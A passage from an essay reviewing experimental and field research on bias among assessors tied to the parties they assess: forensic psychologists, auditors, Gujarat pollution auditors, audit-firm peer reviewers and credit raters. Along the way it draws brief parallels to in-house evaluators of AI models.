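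In the third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a fixed $9 and varied how well the 56 agents knew their principals. Some agents dealt only with the experimenter and never met their principals, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and the rest first chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave much higher private estimates than buyers' agents (p < 0.001), even though their pay did not depend on the price. Closeness did not significantly change the gap (p = 0.30).

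That second null result has the same weakness as the one on pay. The agents who never met their principals leaned toward them by $1.4 million on average, and the others leaned by $3.5 million. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), but the anonymous condition had only about 19 agents, so their average is not clearly different from zero either. A larger experiment might find that distance reduces the bias substantially. It would also need a stronger form of closeness, since a short conversation about hobbies creates much less of it than years of working with the same colleagues.

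### Forensic experts who were misled about their client

Better evidence on professionals comes from the courts, where each side can hire its own psychologist to judge how dangerous an offender is. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes an earlier field study of 23 sexual violence trials in Texas. The prosecution's experts gave higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts did, by a large margin of 1.03 standard deviations.

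Lawyers choose their experts, however, and may have found people who already agreed with them. Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Nine percent would work for the defence but refuse the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those who would refuse the prosecution opposed the death penalty most strongly. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish such selection from an allegiance effect, in which an expert's judgment shifts toward the side that hired her. Only an experiment that assigns experts to sides at random can separate the two effects.

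In the experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and two co-authors offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two common tools for assessing offenders if they would return later for paid consulting. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people signed up and 108 came back. Each met for 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he was with the prosecution and the other half that he was with the defence. The experts then all scored the same files of real offenders, at $100 a file. Only four of them guessed that the job was fake.

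Experts use one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), to rate an offender's psychopathic traits. On each of the three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Short puts these differences at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent. Courts tend to treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger, so a six-point gap can affect whether an offender is seen as dangerous.

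The other tool, the Static-99R, estimates the chance that a sex offender will offend again. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* notes that it is more structured and leaves less to the expert's judgment. Its scores differed in the same direction but by less, between 0.14 and 0.42 standard deviations, which Short describes as not statistically significant. The same experts used both tools on the same files, so differences between people cannot explain the contrast between the tools. The result is what Kunda's account of ambiguous evidence would predict, although the tools differ in more than the discretion they allow.

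A structured tool may only move the evaluator's discretion to a later step. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators, in which those who usually worked for the prosecution reported and interpreted scores differently from those who usually worked for the defence. For example, evaluators can choose which group of offenders to compare a score with. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), an account of a review by Murrie and Boccaccini, notes that prosecution experts were far more likely to use "high-risk" norms, which make the same score look more alarming. A survey cannot rule out the possibility that evaluators who already held different views ended up working for different sides. An AI evaluator with a fixed benchmark score has a similar choice about which earlier model to compare it with.

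The researchers later sent the experts their scores so that they could see how they compared. The experts had the same blind spot about their own bias as the agents in Pittsburgh. When asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, those in public employment named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Experience, specialty and attitude toward sex offenders did not predict the differences. Some experts did not shift, and nobody has established why.

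### Attempts to find the effect again

Nobody appears to have repeated this deception with practising experts. "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again," Boccaccini told Pacific Standard. Later studies have used written cases, mostly with smaller samples or less experienced participants, and their results are mixed.

McAuliff and Arter gave 25 experts a transcript of a police interview with a child who might have been abused. The proportion of comments favourable to the prosecution was 0.84 standard deviations higher among experts on its side than among experts on the defence's side. But the case had four versions, so only about six experts read each one. Despite its title, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports the researchers' view that the effect is more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed, since experts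 on both sides can recognise a terrible interview.

Sauerland and colleagues (2020) produced allegiance bias in students acting as expert witnesses by giving them letters from the defence or the prosecution (*Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*). Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that Arbiyah and colleagues used the same materials but could not produce the bias. In Short's experiment, 82 participants read a police interrogation either by itself or with material from one side, and those given the material tended to agree with it.

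Otzipka and Volbert's study is a stricter test than most because they registered their predictions before collecting data. Their 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how German experts assess witness credibility. All assessed the same ambiguous case of alleged child abuse, working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 on average and those working for the defence at about 20, but the ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.060).

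The side participants worked for did affect which evidence they considered most important (p = 0.047). Those working for the defence chose more items that cast doubt on the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did, although neither group differed significantly from the court's experts. They also found the case easier than the court's experts did, perhaps because their instructions presented only one view of it. The researchers planned for at least 206 participants but could not find enough qualified people, so the study might have missed a modest effect on the ratings.

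### Money as against taking a side

The allegiance effect can occur without a financial stake in the answer. In Moore and colleagues' third experiment, agents paid a fixed fee still favoured their own side. Otzipka and Volbert's participants received a small voucher whose value did not depend on who had hired them.

It is less clear why taking a side changes people's judgment. In most of these experiments, the participants who joined a side also read its arguments, and some saw its preferred figure or spoke for it in public. Any of these could shift an estimate without loyalty playing a part. The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study may also have had a financial motive. Both groups earned the same fee, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes lawyers hinting at more paid work in the future. Murrie and Boccaccini think that money, group loyalty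 and a preference for confirming evidence could all contribute, depending on the expert and the situation.

The local-office bonus in Das and colleagues' experiment lowered what auditors would accept, but did not necessarily change what they believed. No experiment described here involved both a large financial stake and payment for accurate private judgments. Paying AI evaluators in cash, as some have proposed, would therefore remove an incentive whose effect on belief is largely unmeasured, and the evaluators would still work for the company whose model they judge.

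## Does technical expertise reduce the pull?

Expertise does not make assessors immune to bias. The auditors who favoured the company in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's first experiment worked for a Big Four firm, and the forensic experts who scored offenders higher for the prosecution were experienced practitioners. Expertise could still help considerably if better-qualified assessors are less biased than their colleagues. But they might be more biased, in which case an employer that relied on its staff's skill as a safeguard would make the problem worse.

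Researchers use "expertise" to mean at least four things: measured skill, years of experience, an assessor's belief about her own expertise, and the beliefs of the people around her about it. Measured skill is how well someone does on a test or on a task with a known answer. Years of experience are easier to count, but people can spend decades in a job without becoming good at every part of it. A result about one of the four may not hold for the others.

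Experienced professionals can know less than their years in the job suggest. In *Offsetting Misstatements*, Messier and Schmidt (2018) gave a case on valuing rental property to 143 fully qualified German auditors with an average of 14.5 years in the profession. Asked how well they knew the two relevant accounting standards, on a scale from 1 (very familiar) to 9 (not familiar), the auditors gave an average answer of 5.6, which was less familiar than the researchers had expected.

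### Skill at the task

The most direct claim that expertise protects auditors is about going-concern judgments, in which an auditor decides whether a company can stay in business. An auditor with serious doubts must say so in the audit report, but lenders who read the warning may withdraw their money and cause the company to fail. An auditor who fears this self-fulfilling prophecy has a respectable reason to keep quiet, and keeping quiet also suits the client.

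Guiral, Rodgers and colleagues (2015), in *Can expertise mitigate auditors’ unintentional biases?*, ran a laboratory experiment on European auditors' judgments. They started from the moral seduction theory, which holds that conflicts of interest bias auditors without their noticing, and concluded that expertise reduces this bias. Problem-solving ability strengthened the auditors' sense of themselves as watchdogs for the public, while task-specific experience made them less afraid that a warning about a client's finances would become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

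A plausible explanation for the result on experience is that an auditor who has issued several warnings and seen some of the companies survive has less reason to fear issuing another. If so, experience helped by removing one excuse for leniency, and it may not help an auditor who has others.

Guiral and colleagues' conclusion may also depend on the kind of judgment they chose. Auditors who judge whether a company will survive can learn from their mistakes, because the company eventually fails or survives. An auditor who accepts a doubtful property valuation may never find out whether she was right, so twenty years of such decisions might teach her very little. Researchers also cannot assign expertise at random, and auditors with more of it may differ from the others in seniority, confidence or the clients they have worked for.

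Garza, Fitzgerald and Smith examined general intelligence, as distinct from auditing skill, in a study they presented at an accounting conference. Most of their auditors at first recognised that management wanted something unreasonable, but many of them then judged it acceptable to record what management wanted. Auditors with higher cognitive ability held out more persistently, but only when they directed their effort at resisting management's preference.

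The auditors who gave way had already spotted the problem, so they did not lack the skill to see it. It is less clear whether they changed their minds or merely gave in. Personality also mattered in Garza and colleagues' study. Agreeable auditors held out less, conscientious ones did no better than anyone else, and those who identified strongly with their profession did worse. These are correlations, but the last gives some reason to doubt that professional pride keeps auditors honest.

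### Years in the profession

Messier and Schmidt's experiment is the main evidence that experience can strengthen the pull. Each auditor played the partner in charge of auditing a listed company whose accounts contained two errors, one overstating profit and the other understating it by slightly less. Correcting both would reduce profit by about €120,000, just enough for the managers to lose their bonus.

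In the version without pressure, the client took up 5 percent of the partner's time and its managers did not object to corrections. In the version with pressure, it took up 25 percent, and the finance chief and chief accountant complained that the auditor was insisting on "minor issues". The researchers also varied whether the two errors were in the same account or different ones. Auditing standards are more tolerant of offsetting errors against each other within a single account.

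Pressure affected auditors' demands only when the errors were in different accounts. In that case, 95.7 percent demanded full correction without pressure and 73.9 percent with it. When the errors were in the same account, 68 percent demanded full correction with or without pressure. Many auditors apparently felt free not to demand full correction of those errors even when no one pressed them.

Messier and Schmidt had made no prediction about experience, but they found that each additional year in auditing raised an auditor's odds of demanding full correction by 18 percent without pressure and lowered them by 15 percent with it. These effects compound, so ten extra years would multiply the odds by about five without pressure and cut them to about a fifth with it.

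A simpler count shows a similar pattern. Two versions of the case included pressure, one with the small net error and one with a larger error. The table shows how many of the auditors who read either version insisted on corrections large enough to deny the managers their bonus.

| Years in auditing | Auditors under pressure | Denied the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 32 | 94% |
| 11 to 20 | 49 | 76% |
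| More than 20 | 14 | 50% |

Among auditors who faced no pressure, the more experienced were stricter, so the pressure seems to have affected veterans more than their juniors. This is evidence against one innocent explanation, that veterans have learned not to fuss over small errors.

The finding is less secure than it looks, however, because a follow-up by Messier and Schmidt adds almost nothing to the case that experience makes auditors give way. In the follow-up, 31 more auditors faced the managers' complaints but read nothing about the client's importance. Each year of experience lowered their odds of full correction by only 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The researchers still describe the result as similar to the first one, because the difference between auditors with and without pressure remained (p = 0.047, one-tailed). But they recruited no new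 auditors without pressure and instead compared the 31 with the no-pressure group from the original experiment, so they reused the 18 percent rise rather than replicating it.

The kind of experience matters too. The invented client was listed on the stock exchange, and the researchers separately recorded how long each auditor had worked with listed companies. Each year of that experience raised the odds of denying the bonus in three of the four versions of the case, by 3, 15 and 30 percent, and lowered them by 8 percent in the fourth. Auditors with more total years of experience, by contrast, were more likely to yield. This difference fits Guiral and colleagues' emphasis on experience with the task, although nobody predicted it and the groups were small.

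Auditors with more years of service also tend to have been promoted, which brings them a larger share of the client's fees. Among auditors under pressure who found the errors in different accounts, eight of the 13 partners denied the bonus, compared with 32 of the 34 others. Partners gain most when a client stays, so their conduct may reflect their interests more than their knowledge. Auditors who keep quarrelling with clients may also leave the profession before they reach twenty years. An experiment that only records experience can't separate these possibilities.

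Some older research is consistent with Messier and Schmidt's first experiment. They cite Haynes, Jenkins and Nutt, who found in 1998 that more experienced auditors supported the client's position more strongly once they had a clear idea of what the client wanted. Other researchers found junior auditors more sceptical than senior ones. But experience did not predict the differences among the forensic experts Murrie and Boccaccini studied.

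Experience may reduce one bias without reducing the pull of commercial incentives. In *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?*, Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues (2024) examined whether last year's audit opinion influences this year's. It influenced 175 people without audit experience, and a second experiment with 83 working auditors suggested that the effect weakens with experience. But the researchers varied the company's finances and its previous opinion, not what a client wanted, so the study doesn't show whether experience helps auditors resist a client's wishes.

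The evidence from that second experiment is also thin. Its most experienced group had 20 people with more than three years in the job. They were spread over eight versions of the case, so only two or three of them read each version. Everyone in Messier and Schmidt's main experiment had at least six years of experience.

### Being thought an expert

Perceived technical expertise includes both assessors' belief in their own expertise and other people's belief in it. No experiment appears to have measured or varied auditors' confidence in their own technical expertise in a setting where the client prefers a particular answer. It is therefore unclear whether such confidence strengthens or weakens the pull toward that answer.

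Technical expertise could strengthen the pull or weaken it. The Journal of Accountancy warns that accountants may overestimate their ability to audit fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for. Such overconfidence can show up as cutting a search short or considering only one possibility. On Kunda's account, the facts that support a welcome answer come to mind first, so an auditor who stops looking early is more likely to keep that answer. But an auditor who trusts her own knowledge may also be more willing to tell a finance chief that he is wrong.

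The closest evidence is from Moore and colleagues' third experiment, in which the agents were both biased and overconfident about their valuations. But these agents were members of the public, and being confident in one estimate differs from believing oneself an expert.

Researchers know more about how auditors respond to other people's apparent expertise. Auditors often bring in specialists, such as property valuers, to check estimates they can't easily assess themselves. In *Does Status Equal Substance?*, Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2022) asked 170 experienced Dutch auditors to assess a company's rental properties with a specialist's help. The value depended on the discount rate used to convert future rents into a present value. A lower rate gives a higher value, and the client wanted 4.7 percent, which was lower than the rate the industry's leaders used.

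The researchers made some of the specialists seem more important but no better qualified. They first surveyed 53 other auditors about which traits signal competence and which signal only social standing. They then gave the high-status specialist traits that signal only social standing: a seat on the board of a well-known charity, attendance at social events with politicians, great self-confidence and a habit of speaking first in meetings. The ordinary specialist had the same professional record but none of these traits.

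Auditors rated the high-status specialist as more competent as well as more influential. They treated status as a sign of competence until something prompted them to separate the two, which they were able to do. In a later stage, learning that the specialist held a valuation certificate raised their opinion of the specialist's competence a good deal, while learning that the specialist played tennis with the firm's senior partners did not.

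Auditing standards may encourage the mistake, since they tell auditors to judge a specialist's competence partly by reputation among peers.

The specialist's high status could still help the auditor resist the client. When a specialist disagreed with the client and explained why, auditors chose a rate about 0.22 percentage points higher if the specialist had high status. Based on the case's figures, that would lower the properties' value by roughly 5 percent. The effect was concentrated among junior auditors, who put the most reasonable rate at 6.05 percent with a high-status specialist and 5.65 percent with an ordinary one. Managers and partners put it at 5.90 and 5.87 percent, respectively. Gold and colleagues think juniors benefit more from an influential ally.

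The way auditors treated the specialist's competence was more worrying. When the specialist agreed with the client and gave good reasons, auditors who thought the specialist more competent accepted lower rates, which favoured the client. When the specialist disagreed, perceived competence was unrelated to the rate auditors chose. Gold and colleagues suggest that auditors use a specialist's supposed competence to justify siding with the client but not to justify a challenge. This would be a familiar kind of motivated reasoning, but the evidence is correlational. The specialist's status made no overall difference to the rate when specialist and client agreed, so any effect through perceived competence was small.

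In a second experiment with 41 auditors, the specialist endorsed the client's rate and then produced a weak report to support it. Auditors read the same report but rated the high-status specialist less credible than the ordinary one, at 5.1 on average compared with 5.9. High status seems to have raised their expectations, so the weak report hurt that specialist's credibility more.

The apparent expertise of people on the client's side is a more direct threat to auditors' judgment. The accountants' institute ICAEW describes authority bias as a long-standing problem in audit firms and notes that auditors can also defer too readily to experts employed by a client's management. In-house AI evaluators face a similar problem when the engineers who built a model explain away a bad result.

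Nöteberg, Hunton and Gomaa (2006), in *The Impact of Client Expertise, Client Gender and Auditor Gender*, gave 158 auditors a case about a computer maker whose inventory seemed to be overvalued by $400,000. The finance chief then offered several reasons for leaving the value alone. Some auditors read that the finance chief had a professional accounting qualification, a master's degree and 15 years of experience, while the others read that the finance chief had neither qualification and only five years of experience. Auditors who thought the finance chief was an expert recommended an average write-down of $190,815, and the rest recommended $321,714.

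Relying on those figures would be unwise, because journals later retracted many of Hunton's papers after his university concluded that he had fabricated data in some of them. The initial recommendations in this experiment are also strikingly uniform, with all 158 auditors choosing exactly $400,000. However, Nöteberg and colleagues cite several earlier experiments by different researchers that support the general finding. In one from 1994, auditors found a client's explanation more persuasive if the client seemed highly competent.

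An auditor can reasonably defer somewhat to a competent finance chief, who is more likely to know why old stock will still sell. But a well-qualified finance chief wants the higher valuation as much as a poorly qualified one does and is probably better at defending it. The auditor gives the finance chief's explanation too much weight if she treats it like one from a disinterested expert.

### Fewer defensible answers, or better excuses

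Expertise could weaken or strengthen motivated reasoning. It could weaken it by narrowing the range of answers a person can defend. In Messier and Schmidt's hypothetical case, for example, a client assumed that its tenants would renew their leases at the old rents, although accounting rules called for an estimate of future market rents. An auditor who didn't know the rule might have accepted the assumption in good faith, but one who knew it would have found that much harder.

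Alternatively, expertise could supply better justifications for the answer a person already wants. Auditors set one threshold for errors that matter to the accounts as a whole and a lower one for errors in a single account, and the standards are unclear about how to treat an error that falls between the two. Some practising auditors told Messier and Schmidt that such an error needs no correction because the accounts as a whole are still sound, while others said it must be corrected because accounts can't be sound if one part of them is wrong. An auditor who knows both arguments can use whichever one suits her.

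Messier and Schmidt lean toward the view that experience helps auditors reach whatever goal they have. It makes them more accurate when they face no pressure, because accuracy is then their goal, but under pressure it helps them find a way to agree with the client. This would explain the reversal in Messier and Schmidt's first experiment, but so would the partners' financial interest in keeping clients. The follow-up also did not reproduce the decline under pressure.

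Both mechanisms probably operate, but on different questions. When specialists can work out the right answer, an expert can rule out the wrong ones. When even the best specialists disagree, expertise supplies more arguments for every side without ruling any out. So an expert may be less susceptible than a novice to commercial pressure on one part of an assessment and more susceptible on another.

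Testing whether skill strengthens motivated reasoning requires a measure of skill, an answer that participants prefer, and a question with a correct answer. The auditing experiments on experience lack at least one of these. The best-known study that has all three is about politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested the numeracy (ability to reason with numbers) of more than a thousand American adults, then gave them a small table of results. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream had cured a rash. For others, it showed whether crime had fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Both versions used the same numbers, and participants had to compare proportions to get the right answer because the largest figure was misleading.

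More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. When it didn't, they often accepted the misleading first impression, apparently because it matched what they wanted to believe. Numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed more than less numerate ones did. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, to protect the beliefs of their political group.

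That result, which would be bad news for anyone who relies on experts' skill to keep them impartial, has not held up well. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) again found that politics biased people's answers, but not that numeracy made the bias worse. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, with their analysis fixed in advance. They too found politically convenient answers, but no good evidence that these became steadily more common as numeracy rose. Numeracy seemed to matter only among people with the very highest scores.

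The original result would have needed careful interpretation even if others had reproduced it. People's prior beliefs could explain it as well as their wishes could, as in some of the studies Kunda reviewed. Partisans also lose nothing by misreading a table in a survey, whereas an auditor may have to defend her reading to a regulator. The replications remove the strongest experimental support for the claim that skilled people are generally better at fooling themselves, but they don't show that skill protects against bias, since numerate people still showed political bias.

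Ballarini and Sloman also found that skill helped when participants had to consider competing interpretations of the numbers before answering. The more numerate were then more likely than the less numerate to choose the correct interpretation, even though it contradicted their beliefs. Numerate people could recognise a better argument against their own side, but they did not reliably look for it. The abler auditors studied by Garza and colleagues showed a similar limit, resisting management only when they focused their effort on what management preferred.

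## Field evidence on auditors and inspectors paid by those they assess

The experiments can't show how large the bias is when an assessor's clients and career are at stake. Measuring it in real assessments is difficult because it requires assessors whose pay arrangements differ for reasons unrelated to what they assess, and a trustworthy second opinion to compare with the first. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that met both requirements. The researchers ran it for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

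### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the regulator. The rules required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

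Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) on average for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000. This gap suggests that the regulator was right and that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

To check the reports, the researchers hired technical staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit and without warning. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the usual arrangement reported that 93 percent of plants met this limit, and 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the back-checks, 19 percent of readings fell in that range, and 59 percent of plants were over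 the limit.

A cluster of readings just below a limit doesn't prove that auditors are lying. Factories might save money by cleaning up only as much as the law demands, or officials might have set a limit that most factories could just meet. In either case, the back-checks would have found the same cluster, and they didn't. Factories also knew the audit date in advance, so some may have run their filters that day and turned them off afterwards. That could explain part of the gap between the audits and the back-checks, but it is unlikely to have produced so many readings just inside the limit.

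The pattern extended beyond particles. Across all the pollutants, 56 percent of back-check readings were within the legal limits, and the share for the auditors' readings was about 29 percentage points higher.

### What the reform did

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, came under a new arrangement with four parts:

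- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- The engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

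In the last audit season of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories under the usual arrangement to compare the two arrangements. The table gives the share of airborne-particle readings that fell just below the limit.

| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Auditors at the reformed factories still reported too many readings as legal, but the excess across all pollutants fell by 23 percentage points, from about 29 to about 5.

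The result does not seem to be due to better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that readings from factories under the new scheme were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The difference was in the same direction but less certain (p = 0.12) in a stricter comparison that also accounted for the back-check results.

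Factories under the reformed arrangement also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the usual arrangement strongly influenced the estimate. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

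### Which part worked, and on what kind of failure

The trial can't show which part of the reform worked, because every reformed factory got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues thought their sample was too small to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would bring in business unless auditors were assigned at random.

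There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other factories, at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Anything else that changed for the reformed factories at the same time could also explain the jump. At factories under the usual arrangement, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently been back-checked, which suggests that the risk of detection has an effect of its own.

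The bundling also makes it hard to isolate the effect of commercial interest, because the reform ended the factory's power over its auditor and, at the same time, made false reports much more likely to be detected. The trial therefore does not show how honest the reports would have been if factories had kept paying their auditors and someone had checked the auditors' work closely.

The false readings in Gujarat were probably knowing misreporting rather than distorted judgment. A particle concentration requires little interpretation, and an auditor who never took the sample had no evidence to misjudge. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some factories were cleaner than their auditors said. An auditor sincerely biased toward the client would be unlikely to make it look dirtier than it was, but one inventing a figure might, because a number just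 inside the limit attracts no attention and takes no effort to obtain. The auditors' apparent response to the bonus also fits the economic account of their incentives.

Duflo and colleagues present the trial partly as a test of the claim by Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors cannot remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The trial shows that changing incentives can make the same firms report more honestly. It is much weaker evidence about sincere bias, because random assignment loosened the auditors' ties to the factories and the work required little judgment.

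### Fees and warnings about failing companies

Financial audits involve much more judgment, and researchers have no second set of measurements to check them against, so they study going-concern warnings instead. If auditors favour the clients they depend on, those clients should receive fewer warnings than equally troubled companies that matter less to the auditor.

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for this in the local offices of the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms. No client made up as much as 0.2 percent of the sales that one of these firms audited nationally, but the average client made up about 8 percent of the sales its local office audited, and losing a large client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for partners. The sample contained 2,439 American companies that had made a loss or had negative cash flow in 1996, of which 224 received a warning.

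The clients that mattered most to an office were slightly more likely to receive one (p = 0.06), the opposite of what dependence on fees would predict. In a larger sample, such clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs at a different time from when the cash changes hands. Managers can use accruals to move profit between years, so smaller ones suggest a stricter auditor.

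Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of damage to their firm's reputation outweighed their wish to keep the fee. A large client pays more but can also do the firm more damage. By their calculation, a lawsuit to recover a 10 percent fall in General Motors' market value would have been for more than the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. Francis, who held a professorship named after one of those firms, KPMG, sent the draft in 2000 to the American securities regulator, which was considering a ban on auditors consulting for their audit clients. He told the regulator there was no evidence that dependence on large clients' fees made auditors lenient.

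That was more than the study could support. Reynolds and Francis did not have the fees, so they measured a client's importance by the logarithm of its sales, divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients. Logarithms shrink large differences, so a company with $1.4 billion in sales counts for only about a fifth more than one with $140 million. A client's score therefore depends mostly on how many listed clients the office has, and the result may be due more to small offices than to big clients. The result did hold when they excluded offices with fewer than three clients.

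Later studies looked at fees directly. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between going-concern warnings and auditors' fees, whether for audits, for consulting and other non-audit services, or in total. They too attributed this to reputation and the cost of lawsuits. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* found that higher audit fees were associated with more warnings among struggling manufacturers, but again found no significant link with non-audit fees.

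However, Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found that higher non-audit fees reduced the share of warnings around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange also found fewer warnings for Australian companies that paid their auditors more for other services, but the auditors' opinions on those companies were more accurate. Auditors may learn something useful about a company by advising it, in which case some of the missing warnings would have been false alarms.

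### Why the audit records are hard to read

The effect of audit fees is hard to isolate, mainly because fees aren't assigned at random. A company in trouble takes longer to audit, so it pays more, and it is also more likely to deserve a warning. Fees and warnings could therefore rise together, or show no correlation, even if higher fees made auditors more lenient. Statistical controls for financial distress help, but they capture only the distress that published accounts reveal.

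Auditors and clients also choose each other. Audit firms are more likely to resign from risky clients, and companies that receive a warning are more likely to change auditors. If a strict auditor drops a failing company and a lenient one takes it on, a simple count of warnings could make the lenient auditor look stricter because its clients are riskier. In Gujarat, random assignment removed this problem.

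Going-concern warnings are also a crude measure. Fewer than one in ten of the distressed companies in Reynolds and Francis's sample received one, and an auditor can be lenient about the value of stock or property for years without having to decide whether to issue a warning. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that the studies that found no effect may have used measures too weak to detect one.

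In all these studies, the client paid the auditor. The researchers compared auditors who depended more on a client with those who depended less, much as most of the experiments compared more pressure with less. Reynolds and Francis say that their design assumes auditors report objectively on smaller clients. If auditors slightly favor every client who pays them, such a study would not detect it.

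The null results are still evidence against the idea that a bigger fee buys a more lenient public verdict, at least from large audit firms on a question as conspicuous as whether a company will survive. They are consistent with Kerler's experiment, in which a client's financial importance made no difference to auditors' answers.

### Audit firms that chose their own reviewers

Until 2004, American audit firms inspected one another. Every three years, a reviewer examined a firm's quality controls by interviewing staff and sampling working papers, then published an opinion. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied 1,001 of these reviews. In 914 of them, the reviewer was another audit firm, which the reviewed firm could choose. Critics called the system "clubby", and the profession's oversight board complained that it had lost credibility.

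The reviews were more informative than this suggests. More than half of the firms had at least one significant weakness listed in their published opinion, although only 41 received one of the two worst grades. Over the next year, the number of clients rose by an average of 3.5 percent at firms with a clean opinion and fell by 6.8 percent at firms with one of the two worst grades. The opinions did not correlate with gains and losses in the year before the review, so clients were probably reacting to new information rather than to a reputation they already knew. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have had a client whose misleading accounts led to action by the securities regulator.

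But an informative opinion can also be biased. If every reviewer graded generously, clients could still use the grades to tell better firms from worse ones. Hilary and Lennox found signs of such generosity. Reviewers who did not compete with the firm they reviewed gave more favourable opinions than local rivals did. Review teams appointed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants gave less favourable opinions, though there were only 14 such reviews.

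The gap between rivals and other reviewers has at least two possible explanations. Distant reviewers may have been too kind, or competitors may have been too harsh because they stood to win the firm's clients. Bias is also hard to measure here because firms chose their reviewers, a problem shared with the evidence on audit fees. If firms that expected a bad review looked for distant reviewers, those reviewers would have seen worse firms, and the true gap in generosity would be larger than the measured one.

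### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but today the company issuing the bond usually pays for them. Of the two largest agencies, Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974.

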